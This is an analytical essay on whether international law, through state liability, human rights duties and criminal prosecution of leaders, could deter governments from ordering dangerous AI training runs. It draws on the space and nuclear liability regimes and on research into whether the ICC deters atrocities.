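Critics of the precautionary principle object that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, who accepts it for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Their reply is fair when the benefits are commercial but less convincing when they are medical, because a president who expects a new AI system to cure diseases can also appeal to the right to life.

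The third step has the best support. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject. In its General Comment 36, the Committee wrote that states must deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. This comes close to an endangerment offence for states. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip. In one Turkish case, the authorities had received an expert warning about a tip, much like the advisers' memo, two years before a methane explosion there killed 39 people.

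The supporting cases still fall short of AI in several ways:

- **Authority.** The Committee's comments are influential but do not bind states, and General Comment 36 endorses precaution expressly only for environmental threats.
- **Distance in time.** Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the Committee considered a threat to Australian islanders from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But most of its members found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.
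- **Foreigners.** Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote in 2017 that a state can be responsible for people harmed abroad by activities on its territory. In 2024 the European Court rejected that approach for climate change, when young people in Portugal tried to sue 32 other countries.

The last problem matters less for extinction, which would also kill a government's own citizens. It matters a great deal for the president in the example, because the predicted deaths are abroad.

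On the fourth step, the cases leave governments a wide choice of means. A state has to assess the danger, license the activity and supervise it. A government that did all this in good faith and then allowed the training run might well have complied. The argument therefore gives more support to a duty to regulate than to a duty to stop. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open.

Human rights law has a practical advantage, since individuals can often complain without finding a government willing to sue. But the United States does not accept individual complaints under the Covenant, and China has never ratified it.

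### The case against the president's country

Suppose other governments learn that the president ordered the training run despite the advisers' memo warning of a 10 percent chance of mass deaths abroad. They can easily attribute the order to the state, because the president and the government laboratory are both part of it. The memo also proves that the state knew of the danger.

The memo helps the defence on one point, because it is some evidence that the state assessed the risk, which Costa Rica had not done. But it makes the next decisions harder to defend, because the president warned no other government. Secrecy would be a partial excuse at best, since the Commission's 2001 articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security but still require it to cooperate in good faith.

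The president also rejected the two-year delay that the advisers recommended as a precaution. The government would answer that a less careful rival was only a year behind. No court has ruled on that defence. Under the climate opinion, though, states facing a common danger to the environment must make good-faith efforts to agree on joint action. If the same duty applied to AI, a president who never approached the rival would find it hard to argue that racing was the only reasonable choice.

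If the advisers had put the risk at 1 percent, the possible death toll would still call for great care, but a government with strong safeguards would have a decent defence. If the run ended safely, the claim that the government failed to warn would be stronger than any claim about precautions, against which the government would cite the Bosnian judgment. This assumes the court accepted that the duty to prevent harm covers more than environmental harm.

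### Who could sue, and where

Before a disaster there may be no injured state to complain. In the climate opinion, however, the judges described the duty to protect the climate as one that each state owes to all the others. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all", and any state may complain of a breach. A state that has not been injured can demand that the wrongdoer stop and promise not to repeat the breach, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

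Brunnée reasons that every duty to prevent environmental harm is now owed to all states. The judges themselves referred to shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Some writers want to treat cyberspace as a similar "digital commons", which Jensen says would significantly change the law.

A state may have the right to complain but no court that can hear the complaint. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and in a 1995 case about East Timor it held that this applies even when the duty is owed to all states. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, and that declaration contains exceptions. The United States withdrew its own in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it.

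In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the ICJ dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

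A state can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction through a clause in a treaty, but only for disputes under that treaty. Bosnia could sue Serbia because Serbia was bound by such a clause in the Genocide Convention, and the ICJ had no power to rule on breaches of anything else. An AI treaty with a similar clause would probably do more to bring a powerful state before the court than any refinement of customary law.

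The General Assembly can also ask for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. A group of small countries could campaign for one on AI, as Vanuatu did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the duty of prevention applies beyond environmental harm.

### What a court could order

If the ICJ did have jurisdiction, it could declare the breach and require the state to end it, which might mean revoking the president's order. It could do this without proof of harm. Compensation requires damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link to the breach, although some treaties make states pay even without a breach.

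Cases at the ICJ usually take years, and a training run may take months. The most useful remedy would therefore be an interim order to pause the run until judgment. Such orders are binding, but governments have ignored them. In 1973 the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested that summer and the next. It then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the judges closed the case. In 1993 the court ordered Yugoslavia (later Serbia) to do everything in its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia, but the Srebrenica massacre followed in 1995.

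Bosnia received no compensation either, because the judges found no sufficient causal link between Serbia's inaction and the deaths. Serbia's best efforts might have failed to prevent them, which was no defence to the breach itself but did protect Serbia from having to pay compensation. Gattini's *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* examines how the judges reached that result. A government that ignored a warning about AI could also argue that it owed no compensation if the system might have escaped despite a two-year delay.

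### Why the judgment does not convict the leader

The ICJ found in its judgment that Serbia's leaders, "President Milošević above all", were fully aware of the hatred around Srebrenica. But Slobodan Milošević was not a party to the case, and he had died the year before, during his trial at a different court. The ICJ could not have imprisoned him even if he had lived, because it hears only disputes between states.

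The finding would not have been enough for a criminal conviction anyway. A state can fail to prevent genocide because it should have known of the danger and did nothing, but to convict a person of committing genocide, a prosecutor must prove that the person intended to destroy the group. Likewise, a ruling that the president's country failed in due diligence would show that the state was careless, but not that the president knew the deaths were virtually certain or that ordering the run was a crime. A prosecutor could use some of the same evidence, including the memo, but would have to start a separate case.

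A leader's removal does not end the state's responsibility. Serbians had forced Milošević from power in 2000, but the judges held Serbia responsible for his government's conduct as well as that of its successors. If the president in the example lost the next election to an opponent of the training run, the new government would have to answer the claim, and the country's taxpayers would pay any compensation.

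## Could a state be made to pay for a technological disaster?

A government that wants compensation for a breach of due diligence has to prove that the other state was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. Under state liability, a state has to pay for damage its activity caused, even if it took every precaution. Governments have fully accepted this rule for only one technology, spacecraft.

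### The Space Liability Convention

Governments negotiated the Space Liability Convention for almost a decade before adopting it in 1972, and 100 countries had ratified it by November 2024 (Li, 2025, *Autonomizing Outer Space*). The negotiators mostly worried that pieces of foreign governments' spacecraft would fall on their own countries (Perry, 2025, *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*).

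Only a "launching State" has to pay. Under Article I, in the text printed in the Irish Treaty Series' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), this means any state that:

- launches the object;
- procures the launch, for instance by paying another country for it;
- provides the territory for the launch;
- provides the facility.

Suppose Brazil pays France to launch a satellite from Kazakhstan, and it crashes in Germany. Brazil, France and Kazakhstan are all launching states. Germany can claim the full sum from any one of them, and that state can then seek contributions from the other two. A private company's launch also has a launching state, because it has to take off from some state's territory.

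For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", so it must pay even if it took care. It can reduce what it owes only by showing that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its space activity broke international law. If one country's satellite hits another's in orbit, the first country pays only if it was at fault. The convention does not define fault, and Li notes that many scholars have criticised this omission.

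A claim goes through these steps:

1. A state presents it through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. Injured people cannot use this procedure themselves and depend on a government to take up their case.
2. If a year of talks fails, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member and they choose the chair together. If one side refuses to appoint anybody, the chair decides alone.
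3. The commission publishes its decision. The decision binds the two states only if both have agreed that it should, and otherwise they must merely consider it in good faith.

Compensation has no upper limit and is meant to put victims back where they would have been without the accident. It does not cover the launching state's own nationals.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada, and its ambassador said later that day that any contamination should be insignificant. Canadian teams searched until October and found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's statement of claim, all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The statement appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and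 the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a document from Japan's space agency, JAXA.

| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of the search and clean-up | 13,970,143.66 |
| Canada's claim | 6,041,174.70 |
| Soviet payment | 3,000,000.00 |

Canada claimed only the extra costs of the operation. Nobody had been hurt, so it argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. It did not have to show that Soviet engineers had made a mistake.

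UPI (1981) reported that the two governments settled in April 1981 after three rounds of talks. Canada received about half of its claim, or 21 percent of its costs. The settlement, as printed in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* (1981), does not mention the convention and contains no admission of liability.

Li sees the case as a success, because the two sides could skip the question of fault and negotiate over the amount. That seems right, but the case was also about as easy as one could be. The Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own, and the sum was trivial for a superpower. If it had refused to pay, a Claims Commission could only have made a recommendation, unless the Soviet Union had agreed to be bound. As of November 2024, Canada's was still the only formal claim under the convention.

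Canada also argued, more boldly, that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for all activities with a high degree of risk. If so, this principle might cover a dangerous AI system without a new treaty. But when the International Law Commission reviewed the existing models in 2006, it found that states had themselves accepted liability "essentially" only for outer space.

### Nuclear accidents

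In nuclear power, the company that runs the reactor pays first. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of what AI policy could borrow from other fields, reports that American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could cost more than they owned and insurers would not cover unlimited losses. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which backed a limited amount of private insurance with government money.

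The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 took a similar approach. The operator is liable without proof of fault. No one else is liable, a rule lawyers call channelling, so victims cannot sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve even if the valve caused the accident. Victims know whom to sue, and normally do so in the country where the accident happened. In return, the conventions allow limits on how much the operator pays and how long victims have to claim.

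States pay part of the compensation under the Paris system. According to Tran, it now provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in total. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which is outside the Paris system, has come to tens of billions of euros.

Germany and Austria objected to channelling when governments drafted the Paris Convention, partly because it lets negligent suppliers escape liability. The cap similarly protects the operator from liability above the limit, so victims bear those losses unless a government compensates them.

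### Why no state sued over Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a badly run test. Radioactive fallout spread across Europe, and farmers had to destroy crops and milk. In West Germany alone, about 300,000 people sought compensation from their own government. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing, and no state brought a legal claim against it.

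The main reason was that no treaty applied. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear convention, and Russia signed the Vienna Convention only in May 1996, according to Bellona (2005), an environmental group. Membership might not have helped much, because the convention's 1963 text let a country limit its operator's liability to as little as $5 million, at the gold value of the time.

That left customary law. In *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law review article, Malone considers strict liability the weakest available theory. A claim based on carelessness was more promising, since the Soviet authorities had blamed the plant's staff. But much of the loss came from food that nobody could sell, and Malone notes that international law ordinarily gave no compensation for purely economic loss. There was also no obvious court to hear a claim, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the ICJ's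 jurisdiction over such disputes.

Britain considered a claim against the Soviet Union but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then cite it as a precedent for claims over acid rain from British power stations. Sweden studied the idea and thought a lawsuit unlikely. West Germany demanded payment but did not sue. An Italian farmer did sue the Soviet Union in an Italian court, for $730, but states are usually immune from suit in foreign courts over their public acts.

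The acid rain part of this story may be the most useful for thinking about AI. A government with its own AI companies would have to consider whether a successful claim against the president's country might later be used against it. The countries best able to pressure a major AI power are likely to have the same worry.

### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission tried to fill the gap for hazardous activities that no treaty covers. Its principles, in the text published as the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), set out who should pay when a lawful activity causes significant damage in another country:

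- The operator should be liable without proof of fault.
- The operator should have to carry insurance or another financial guarantee.
- Where appropriate, the industry should have a national fund.
- If all this is not enough, the state where the activity took place should make sure that more money is available.

Foreign victims should also have access to the same remedies as local ones. The operator is whoever was in command or control of the activity at the time, so for a government laboratory it would presumably be the government.

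The last item in the list comes close to state liability, but it uses the word "should", so it is not binding. The official commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) gives the reason the Commission chose a non-binding text, which is that harmonising national laws would be too difficult. The Commission also declined to fix the state's share. Like its 2001 articles on prevention, the principles cover only physical consequences, so they may not apply to a program that shuts down hospitals through computer networks.

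### What could carry over to AI?

Tran compares nuclear liability with environmental law, compensation for vaccine injuries and the handling of financial crises, and finds four features that AI policy might borrow.

| Feature | What it would do | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims need not prove a mistake inside a system nobody fully understands | May seem unfair for harm a developer could not foresee, and may slow innovation |
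| Compensation funds | Pay victims when the harm is spread out or hard to trace | Somebody has to fill the fund, and taxpayers may end up subsidising private profits |
| Channelling | Gives victims one party to sue | The party chosen may be a small company that cannot pay |
| International risk-sharing | Spreads losses too large for one country | Rival powers may not agree to it |

The vaccine schemes are the most encouraging precedent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international bodies compensated people for injuries without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. But Tran thinks using public money this way is harder to justify for AI, because companies develop most of it for profit and its benefits are less clearly public than a vaccine's.

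Channelling liability to one party is difficult because many parties contribute to an AI product. Tran's example is a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is easier to sue but probably poorer. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and doubts that the United States and China would agree on liability while they compete. The study does not propose a design.

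These objections are strongest for ordinary products and much weaker for the president's training run, which involves one laboratory, one owner and a government that ordered the work. Tran accepts that the case for public money is stronger where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

### Replacing the "launching State"

Tran does not examine the space convention, though it is the only one of these models that makes the state primarily liable. To copy it, governments would need a new term for the state that pays. They could use "developing state" and, following Article I of the convention, define it as any state that trains a system, orders or pays for the training, or has the data centre on its territory. They might also include the company's home state.

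Liability is harder to assign for an AI system than for a rocket, which takes off once from a known place, because an AI system can be trained in three countries, copied to a hundred and modified by strangers. Suppose the president's laboratory publishes its system, and a criminal gang in a poor country alters it and uses it to shut down hospitals in Germany. The state that trained the original could be made to pay, but for something the gang did, and Germany would collect very little from the state where the gang worked. Joint liability would let Germany claim from either state, as the space convention does when there are several launching states, but the drafters would still have to decide how much a system can change before its first developer stops being liable.

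The choice would also affect countries that only host computers. Li makes a similar point about space, where a state that only provided the launch site could have to pay for the decisions of an AI-run satellite it never controlled. He would widen the definition of "launching State" to include more of the parties involved. For AI, a rule covering host countries might have the added benefit of giving Norway or Japan good reason to inspect a foreign training run before allowing it.

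A convention would have to settle several other things:

- **Damage.** The space convention covers death, injury, ill health and lost property. Drafters would have to decide whether to add lost data, or the cost of a week without electricity.
- **Proof of origin.** One piece of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic letters on it, and states register the objects they launch. A copied program may carry no such mark, so governments would probably need a register of large training runs.
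- **Defences.** A state could try to reduce its bill by arguing that the German hospitals had been grossly negligent about computer security.

### What current AI agreements provide

No current AI agreement contains anything like this. The most developed agreement is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States signed it that year, but China did not take part in the negotiations.

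Members of the convention must ensure that somebody is accountable when AI harms human rights, and that victims have remedies under national law. The convention does not make one state pay another. Article 3 lets members leave out activities that protect their national security, and excludes national defence altogether. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The president could probably rely on at least one of these exceptions.

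Three initiatives from November 2026 are looser still:

- The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.
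- On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera (2026) reported.
- On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026).

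None of the four imposes financial liability on states or personal liability on leaders. The British and UN proposals have no agreed text yet, so governments could still include a liability clause.

### How much would liability deter?

Suppose governments adopted an AI convention with absolute liability and no cap, and the president's country would really pay. American regulators value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths comes to roughly $10 trillion. If the chance of a disaster that deadly is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion.

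No country could pay $10 trillion. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded victims $52.4 billion, and Iraq took until 2022 to pay it from its oil revenue. If the president's country could pay at most $200 billion, its expected bill is 1 percent of that, or $2 billion, which is 2 percent of the $100 billion expected loss. The victims bear the other 98 percent.

| Damage if the run goes wrong | Expected loss at 1 percent | State's expected bill | Share of the loss |
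|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |

Liability is supposed to make a government take precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose a delay would cost $20 billion and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, which is more than it would cost. But it would reduce the state's expected bill by only $1 billion, so a government that considered only the bill would not delay. Such a government would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would owe $200 billion either way. Most governments have other reasons to avoid killing a million foreigners, but liability would add little to those reasons.

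Governments could try to collect the money in advance by making a state pay the expected loss into a fund before the run starts. For a $10 trillion disaster, the charge would be $10 billion at a 0.1 percent risk, $100 billion at 1 percent, and $1 trillion at 10 percent. Because the charge depends so heavily on the risk estimate, someone other than the president's country would have to settle that estimate.

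Even this limited deterrent disappears with extinction, because no state would survive to claim compensation or pay it. The amount a state could expect to pay therefore rises with the damage up to $200 billion, stays level as the damage grows further, and falls to zero if everybody dies. A state that considered only this liability would expect to pay more for a project that might destroy one foreign city than for one that might end humanity.

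The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a partial solution for lawsuits against AI companies in American courts. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. States could write a similar rule into an AI convention, though the space convention is a poor model because it only compensates victims for what they lost. The rule would also work only if a small accident happened first.

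## Would the threat of prosecution change leaders' decisions?

A president might worry less about compensation, which the treasury would pay, than about going to prison. Political scientists have studied whether the threat of prosecution changes what leaders do, mostly by counting the civilians their governments kill. The results suggest that the threat of prosecution sometimes reduces killing, but also gives some leaders a reason to stay in power. There seem to be no comparable studies of leaders who imposed risks, so applying these results to dangerous technology requires a lot of guesswork.

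### Do governments kill fewer civilians?

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945. They counted the civilians each government intentionally killed each year from 1989 to 2011. After allowing for differences such as how democratic a country was and whether it was at war, they estimated that governments in the ICC killed about 53 civilians for every 100 that non-members killed. One extra ICC investigation a year over three years was associated with a 43 percent fall in these killings.

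Leaders may fear a trial, but they may also fear losing foreign aid or support at home, which Jo and Simmons call social deterrence. Membership in the International Criminal Court did more to reduce killing in countries that received more foreign aid. The threat of losing aid is unlikely to restrain leaders of the United States or China, since neither country depends on it.

Later studies only partly agree. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, looked at countries worldwide from 1989 to 2020 and found no clear effect from joining the court, but an investigation was associated with about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in the country concerned. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* cites research in which the court deterred rebels more effectively than it deterred governments, the opposite of what Jo and Simmons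 found.

The most detailed recent study, Alleyne and Morales-Arilla's *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (2026), concerns Venezuela. In September 2018 six countries asked the ICC's prosecutor to investigate Nicolás Maduro's government. The study compared weekly killings by the security forces shortly before and after the request. Killings by national forces, which Maduro commanded, dropped by about 32 percent, or 11 a week, while killings by local forces did not. In December 2020 the prosecutor concluded that crimes against humanity had probably taken place, but killings did not drop after that.

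Alleyne and Morales-Arilla think the threat works only while a government can still avoid prosecution by behaving better. They argue that by 2020, Maduro's circle had decided that staying in power was its only protection. Miller (2023) similarly suggests in *Without an Army* that armed groups may show restraint after an indictment because they believe it will ease the pressure on them.

A simpler explanation for the second Venezuelan result is that the study could easily have missed a further fall in killings. By December 2020 the national forces were killing about seven people a week, down from about 36 in September 2018. Another fall of a third would have been about two deaths a week, which is less than the standard error of the estimate.

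Occasionally there is direct evidence of a leader's reasons. Dancy reports that in 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that Benjamin Netanyahu had delayed demolishing the Bedouin village of Khan al-Ahmar because he feared provoking the ICC's prosecutor. The ICC still issued a warrant for him in 2024.

### Leaders who cling to power

Hated rulers could once retire into comfortable exile. Idi Amin of Uganda went to Saudi Arabia, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest and the Rome Statute, both groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, the leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go.

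An earlier draft, *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014), covered 1960 to 2010 and counted leaders as responsible if state forces had deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants during their rule. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric, 2015), he also found that civil wars under such leaders had become longer, while leaders in general had become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. He attributes both changes to the same threat, which gives leaders who might one day need exile a reason to avoid atrocities but gives those who have already committed them a reason to keep fighting.

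Krcmaric gave Bashar al-Assad as an example of a ruler who would not leave, but Assad eventually fled to Russia. Exile apparently remains possible for a leader with a protector that can ignore outside pressure.

### Selection effects and small numbers

Governments choose whether to join the ICC. If those already becoming less violent are more likely to join, members will look less violent than non-members even if the court has no effect. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members, and they still found a difference. But researchers can only match countries on things they have measured, and they had no measure of, for example, a new president's private plan to restrain the army.

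Prosecutors also tend to investigate where the killing is worst. Extreme violence often subsides anyway, which can make an investigation look effective. Dancy's figure of 370 deaths is about seven times the average for a country in a year, so it must depend heavily on a few very violent places. The court can also look harmful if it intervenes as a war is getting worse. LSE (2021) reported that the first arrest warrants in Darfur were associated with a more than fivefold rise in civilian deaths, although the court's later actions seemed to reduce them.

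The number of cases is small too. *The International Criminal Court and Organised Violence* (Cacciatori and Kivimäki, 2025) examines all 15 ICC operations. Deaths fell after investigations, but they fell less where great powers had backed the intervention with military resources. Cacciatori and Kivimäki conclude that cooperation works better than threats, but deaths may also have fallen less because great powers get involved in the wars that are hardest to stop.

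Bates (2025), in *Threats and Commitments*, found that peace agreements from 2002 to 2019 had about seven times higher odds of including a commitment to hold trials at home when the country faced a preliminary examination or investigation by the ICC. That result was no longer statistically significant when Bates removed Colombia from the data, but the result for countries where the court had issued warrants still held.

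Together, the studies moderately support the view that an active court restrains some governments. They provide little evidence of how much it restrains a particular president, and almost none about the leaders of great powers.

### From atrocities to risk

The threat of prosecution is weaker for a leader who orders a dangerous training run than for one who orders a massacre, because the first probably expects no victims, while the second knows there will be some. Suppose each leader expects a 5 percent chance of being convicted if they commit a crime. The leader who orders the massacre then faces a 5 percent chance of prison. If the law punishes only deaths, a training run with a 10 percent chance of disaster carries a 0.5 percent chance of prison, and one with a 1 percent chance of disaster carries a 0.05 percent chance. An endangerment offence would in principle raise the chance back to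 5 percent, because the order itself would be the crime, but prosecutors might be reluctant to bring a case when no one had been harmed.

If leaders can be prosecuted only when a disaster happens, how much the threat deters them depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Leaders who see the same evidence will disagree about the risk, and those who think it is smallest will tend to be the ones who go ahead, so the threat is weakest for the leaders most likely to take the risk.

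The harm may also come years after the decision. A president with two years left in office could approve a system that causes a disaster under a successor, after others have modified it. Former leaders are easier to arrest than serving ones, but a trial a decade later would be neither swift nor likely, and criminological research that Jo and Simmons review suggests that swift and likely punishment deters better than severe punishment.

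A large enough disaster would leave no court to try the leader, which is also a problem for financial liability. But the leader and their family would probably die in it too, and a leader who isn't deterred by that is unlikely to be deterred by prison. Criminal law could add the most deterrence for disasters that would kill many foreigners and leave the leader safe at home.

In some respects, leaders may be easier to deter from taking risks than from committing atrocities. Rulers who order massacres are often fighting to stay in power or to stay alive, while the president in the example could accept a two-year delay and still finish the term. The president would also have lawyers and advisers, and time to listen to them.

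If the Venezuelan explanation is right, the best time to threaten the president is before the run starts, when the president can still be sure of avoiding prosecution by waiting. After that, the threat could do harm, because a president who has already committed the offence has a reason to stay in office and to hide an accident when other countries need a warning. A treaty could reduce this danger by offering a much lighter sentence to leaders who stop a run and promptly report what went wrong.

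### "A rival would have built it anyway"

Suppose that the president's run and the rival government's run each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing disaster, and that the rival will certainly go ahead unless the president's run prevents it.

- If the president waits, the total risk is 10 percent.
- If both countries run, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.
- If the president's run makes the rival give up, it is 10 percent.
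- If the president's laboratory is also more careful, with a 5 percent risk, the total is 5 percent.

The excuse therefore holds only if the president's run replaces the rival's. A rival who sees the first system work may well hurry to catch up, and the president will then have nearly doubled the danger.

Criminal courts don't usually accept the excuse that someone else would have done it. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. The Rome Statute's defence of duress requires a threat of imminent death or serious injury, and a rival's research programme would rarely meet that test. But a recklessness offence covers only *unjustified* risks, so the judges would have to consider whether the run made the world more or less safe. They wouldn't have to decide this under a treaty that banned all runs above a fixed size.

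Each leader can also argue that the other would have gone ahead, and each makes the other's claim true by going ahead. If judges accepted this excuse, they might have to acquit both leaders over a disaster that would not have happened if both had waited.

The rival also gives the president an incentive to proceed. The table shows how much each leader might value each outcome, on an arbitrary scale, with the president's score first.

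| | Rival waits | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| **President waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **President runs** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the president gets 2 more points by running than by waiting, and the same is true for the rival. So both run and get 3 points each, though each would have gotten 6 if both had waited. If the threat of prosecution lowers each leader's score for running by 3 points, waiting becomes the better choice for both, and each gets 6.

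If the law binds only the president, the president waits and gets 1, while the rival runs and gets 8. The world then faces one dangerous run instead of two, which may be an improvement unless the remaining laboratory is the more careless one. But a government that foresees this result will not sign the treaty, because it would get 3 without the treaty. Liability for all the rivals also weakens the excuse, because each leader has more reason to expect the others to wait.

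A treaty could deal with this by taking effect only once every major rival had joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has never entered into force because some have not. Penalties may also matter less than they seem to, because if each leader would willingly wait as long as the other did, inspections that proved the other was waiting might be enough.

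### Leaders who avoid written warnings

If an offence requires knowledge, the best evidence against a president is a memo from advisers describing the danger, so a president with a good lawyer would tell them not to write it. This makes a conviction harder. It may also lead to riskier decisions, because advice about the danger can't change the mind of a president who never asks for it.

Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In the United States, for example, this applies to people who believed a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. That would cover a president who suspected a decision was very dangerous and told advisers not to write a memo on the risks, but not one who was confident the decision was safe and didn't ask.

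A better remedy is to make the assessment a legal duty. Before approving a project, the head of government would have to obtain a written, independent estimate of the risk, sign it, and lodge a copy with an outside body. Failing to do so would be an offence, so leaders could no longer escape liability by not knowing the risk. States can already break international law by failing to assess a danger to their neighbours, as Costa Rica did with its road.

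The penalty for not having a risk assessment must be large enough that leaders do not prefer it to a warning. Suppose an endangerment offence carries ten years in prison and prosecutors win one case in five, so the average sentence per prosecution is two years. If prosecutors win nine in ten cases over missing assessments, because they only have to show that the document doesn't exist, a sentence of about 2.2 years gives the same average. Likely punishment seems to deter better than severe punishment, so the lesser offence might deter leaders more.

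Leaders could respond by choosing friendly assessors. Assessors worried about their own liability could instead call every project dangerous, until nobody took them seriously. Letting an outside body choose the assessors would help with the first problem. Requiring numerical estimates might help with the second, since other experts could compare them across projects. Neither rule would stop a president from reading an honest estimate of 10 percent and proceeding, but the president would then have the knowledge that the main offence requires.

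### The case for a law that rarely convicts

A law can affect leaders who never stand trial. Just Security's *Assessing the ICC’s Impact in Ukraine* reviews the first three years of the warrant for Vladimir Putin. He skipped a summit in South Africa in 2023 and would have risked arrest in Brazil, but he could still visit China, India and the United States. The warrant has not isolated him or weakened him at home. Some evidence suggests it affected the conduct it covered. Russia at least publicly stopped the mass transfer of Ukrainian children into foster care, and 1,345 children had returned by June 2025. But Russia may also have become better at hiding the transfers, and its attacks on civilians continued.

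Travel limits would hinder a president who expects to negotiate with allies, but they would probably matter much less to that president than winning a technological race. Stigma also depends on how much other governments need the leader's country. Many governments outside Europe kept dealing with Putin because they needed trade or security from Russia, and more of them would have reason to overlook a warrant for the leader of a country that supplied their AI.

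The effect on subordinates may matter more. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla suggest that individual Venezuelan officers may have held back because they feared for themselves. A president can't train an AI system alone, and the engineers and officials involved may want to work or travel abroad long after the president has retired. A criminal prohibition gives them a stronger reason to refuse than their own opinion of the risk. They would still need protection at home, where refusing an order might get them fired or be a crime. The prohibition would also have to be clear, because an order to exceed a computing limit is less obviously criminal than an order to shoot prisoners.

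Finally, a criminal law states publicly what nobody may do. Dancy argues that international courts prevent atrocities mainly by expressing such norms, citing evidence that longer and more numerous prison sentences were associated with fewer civilian deaths in the same country, in its region and worldwide. The worldwide result is the weakest. The worldwide total of sentences in a given year is the same for every country, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that changed over the 32 years studied. Because the argument rests on prison sentences, it also offers little support for a law under which nobody is ever convicted.

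Prosecutions can also look like foreign interference or a double standard. Uhuru Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, both facing ICC charges, campaigned against foreign interference and won Kenya's 2013 election. Just Security reports that the American government helped the ICC over Russia but attacked it over Israel, and that many people in Africa, Asia and Latin America saw a double standard. They would probably see another if the first leader prosecuted for a dangerous AI project came from a country with a small AI industry and no Security Council veto.
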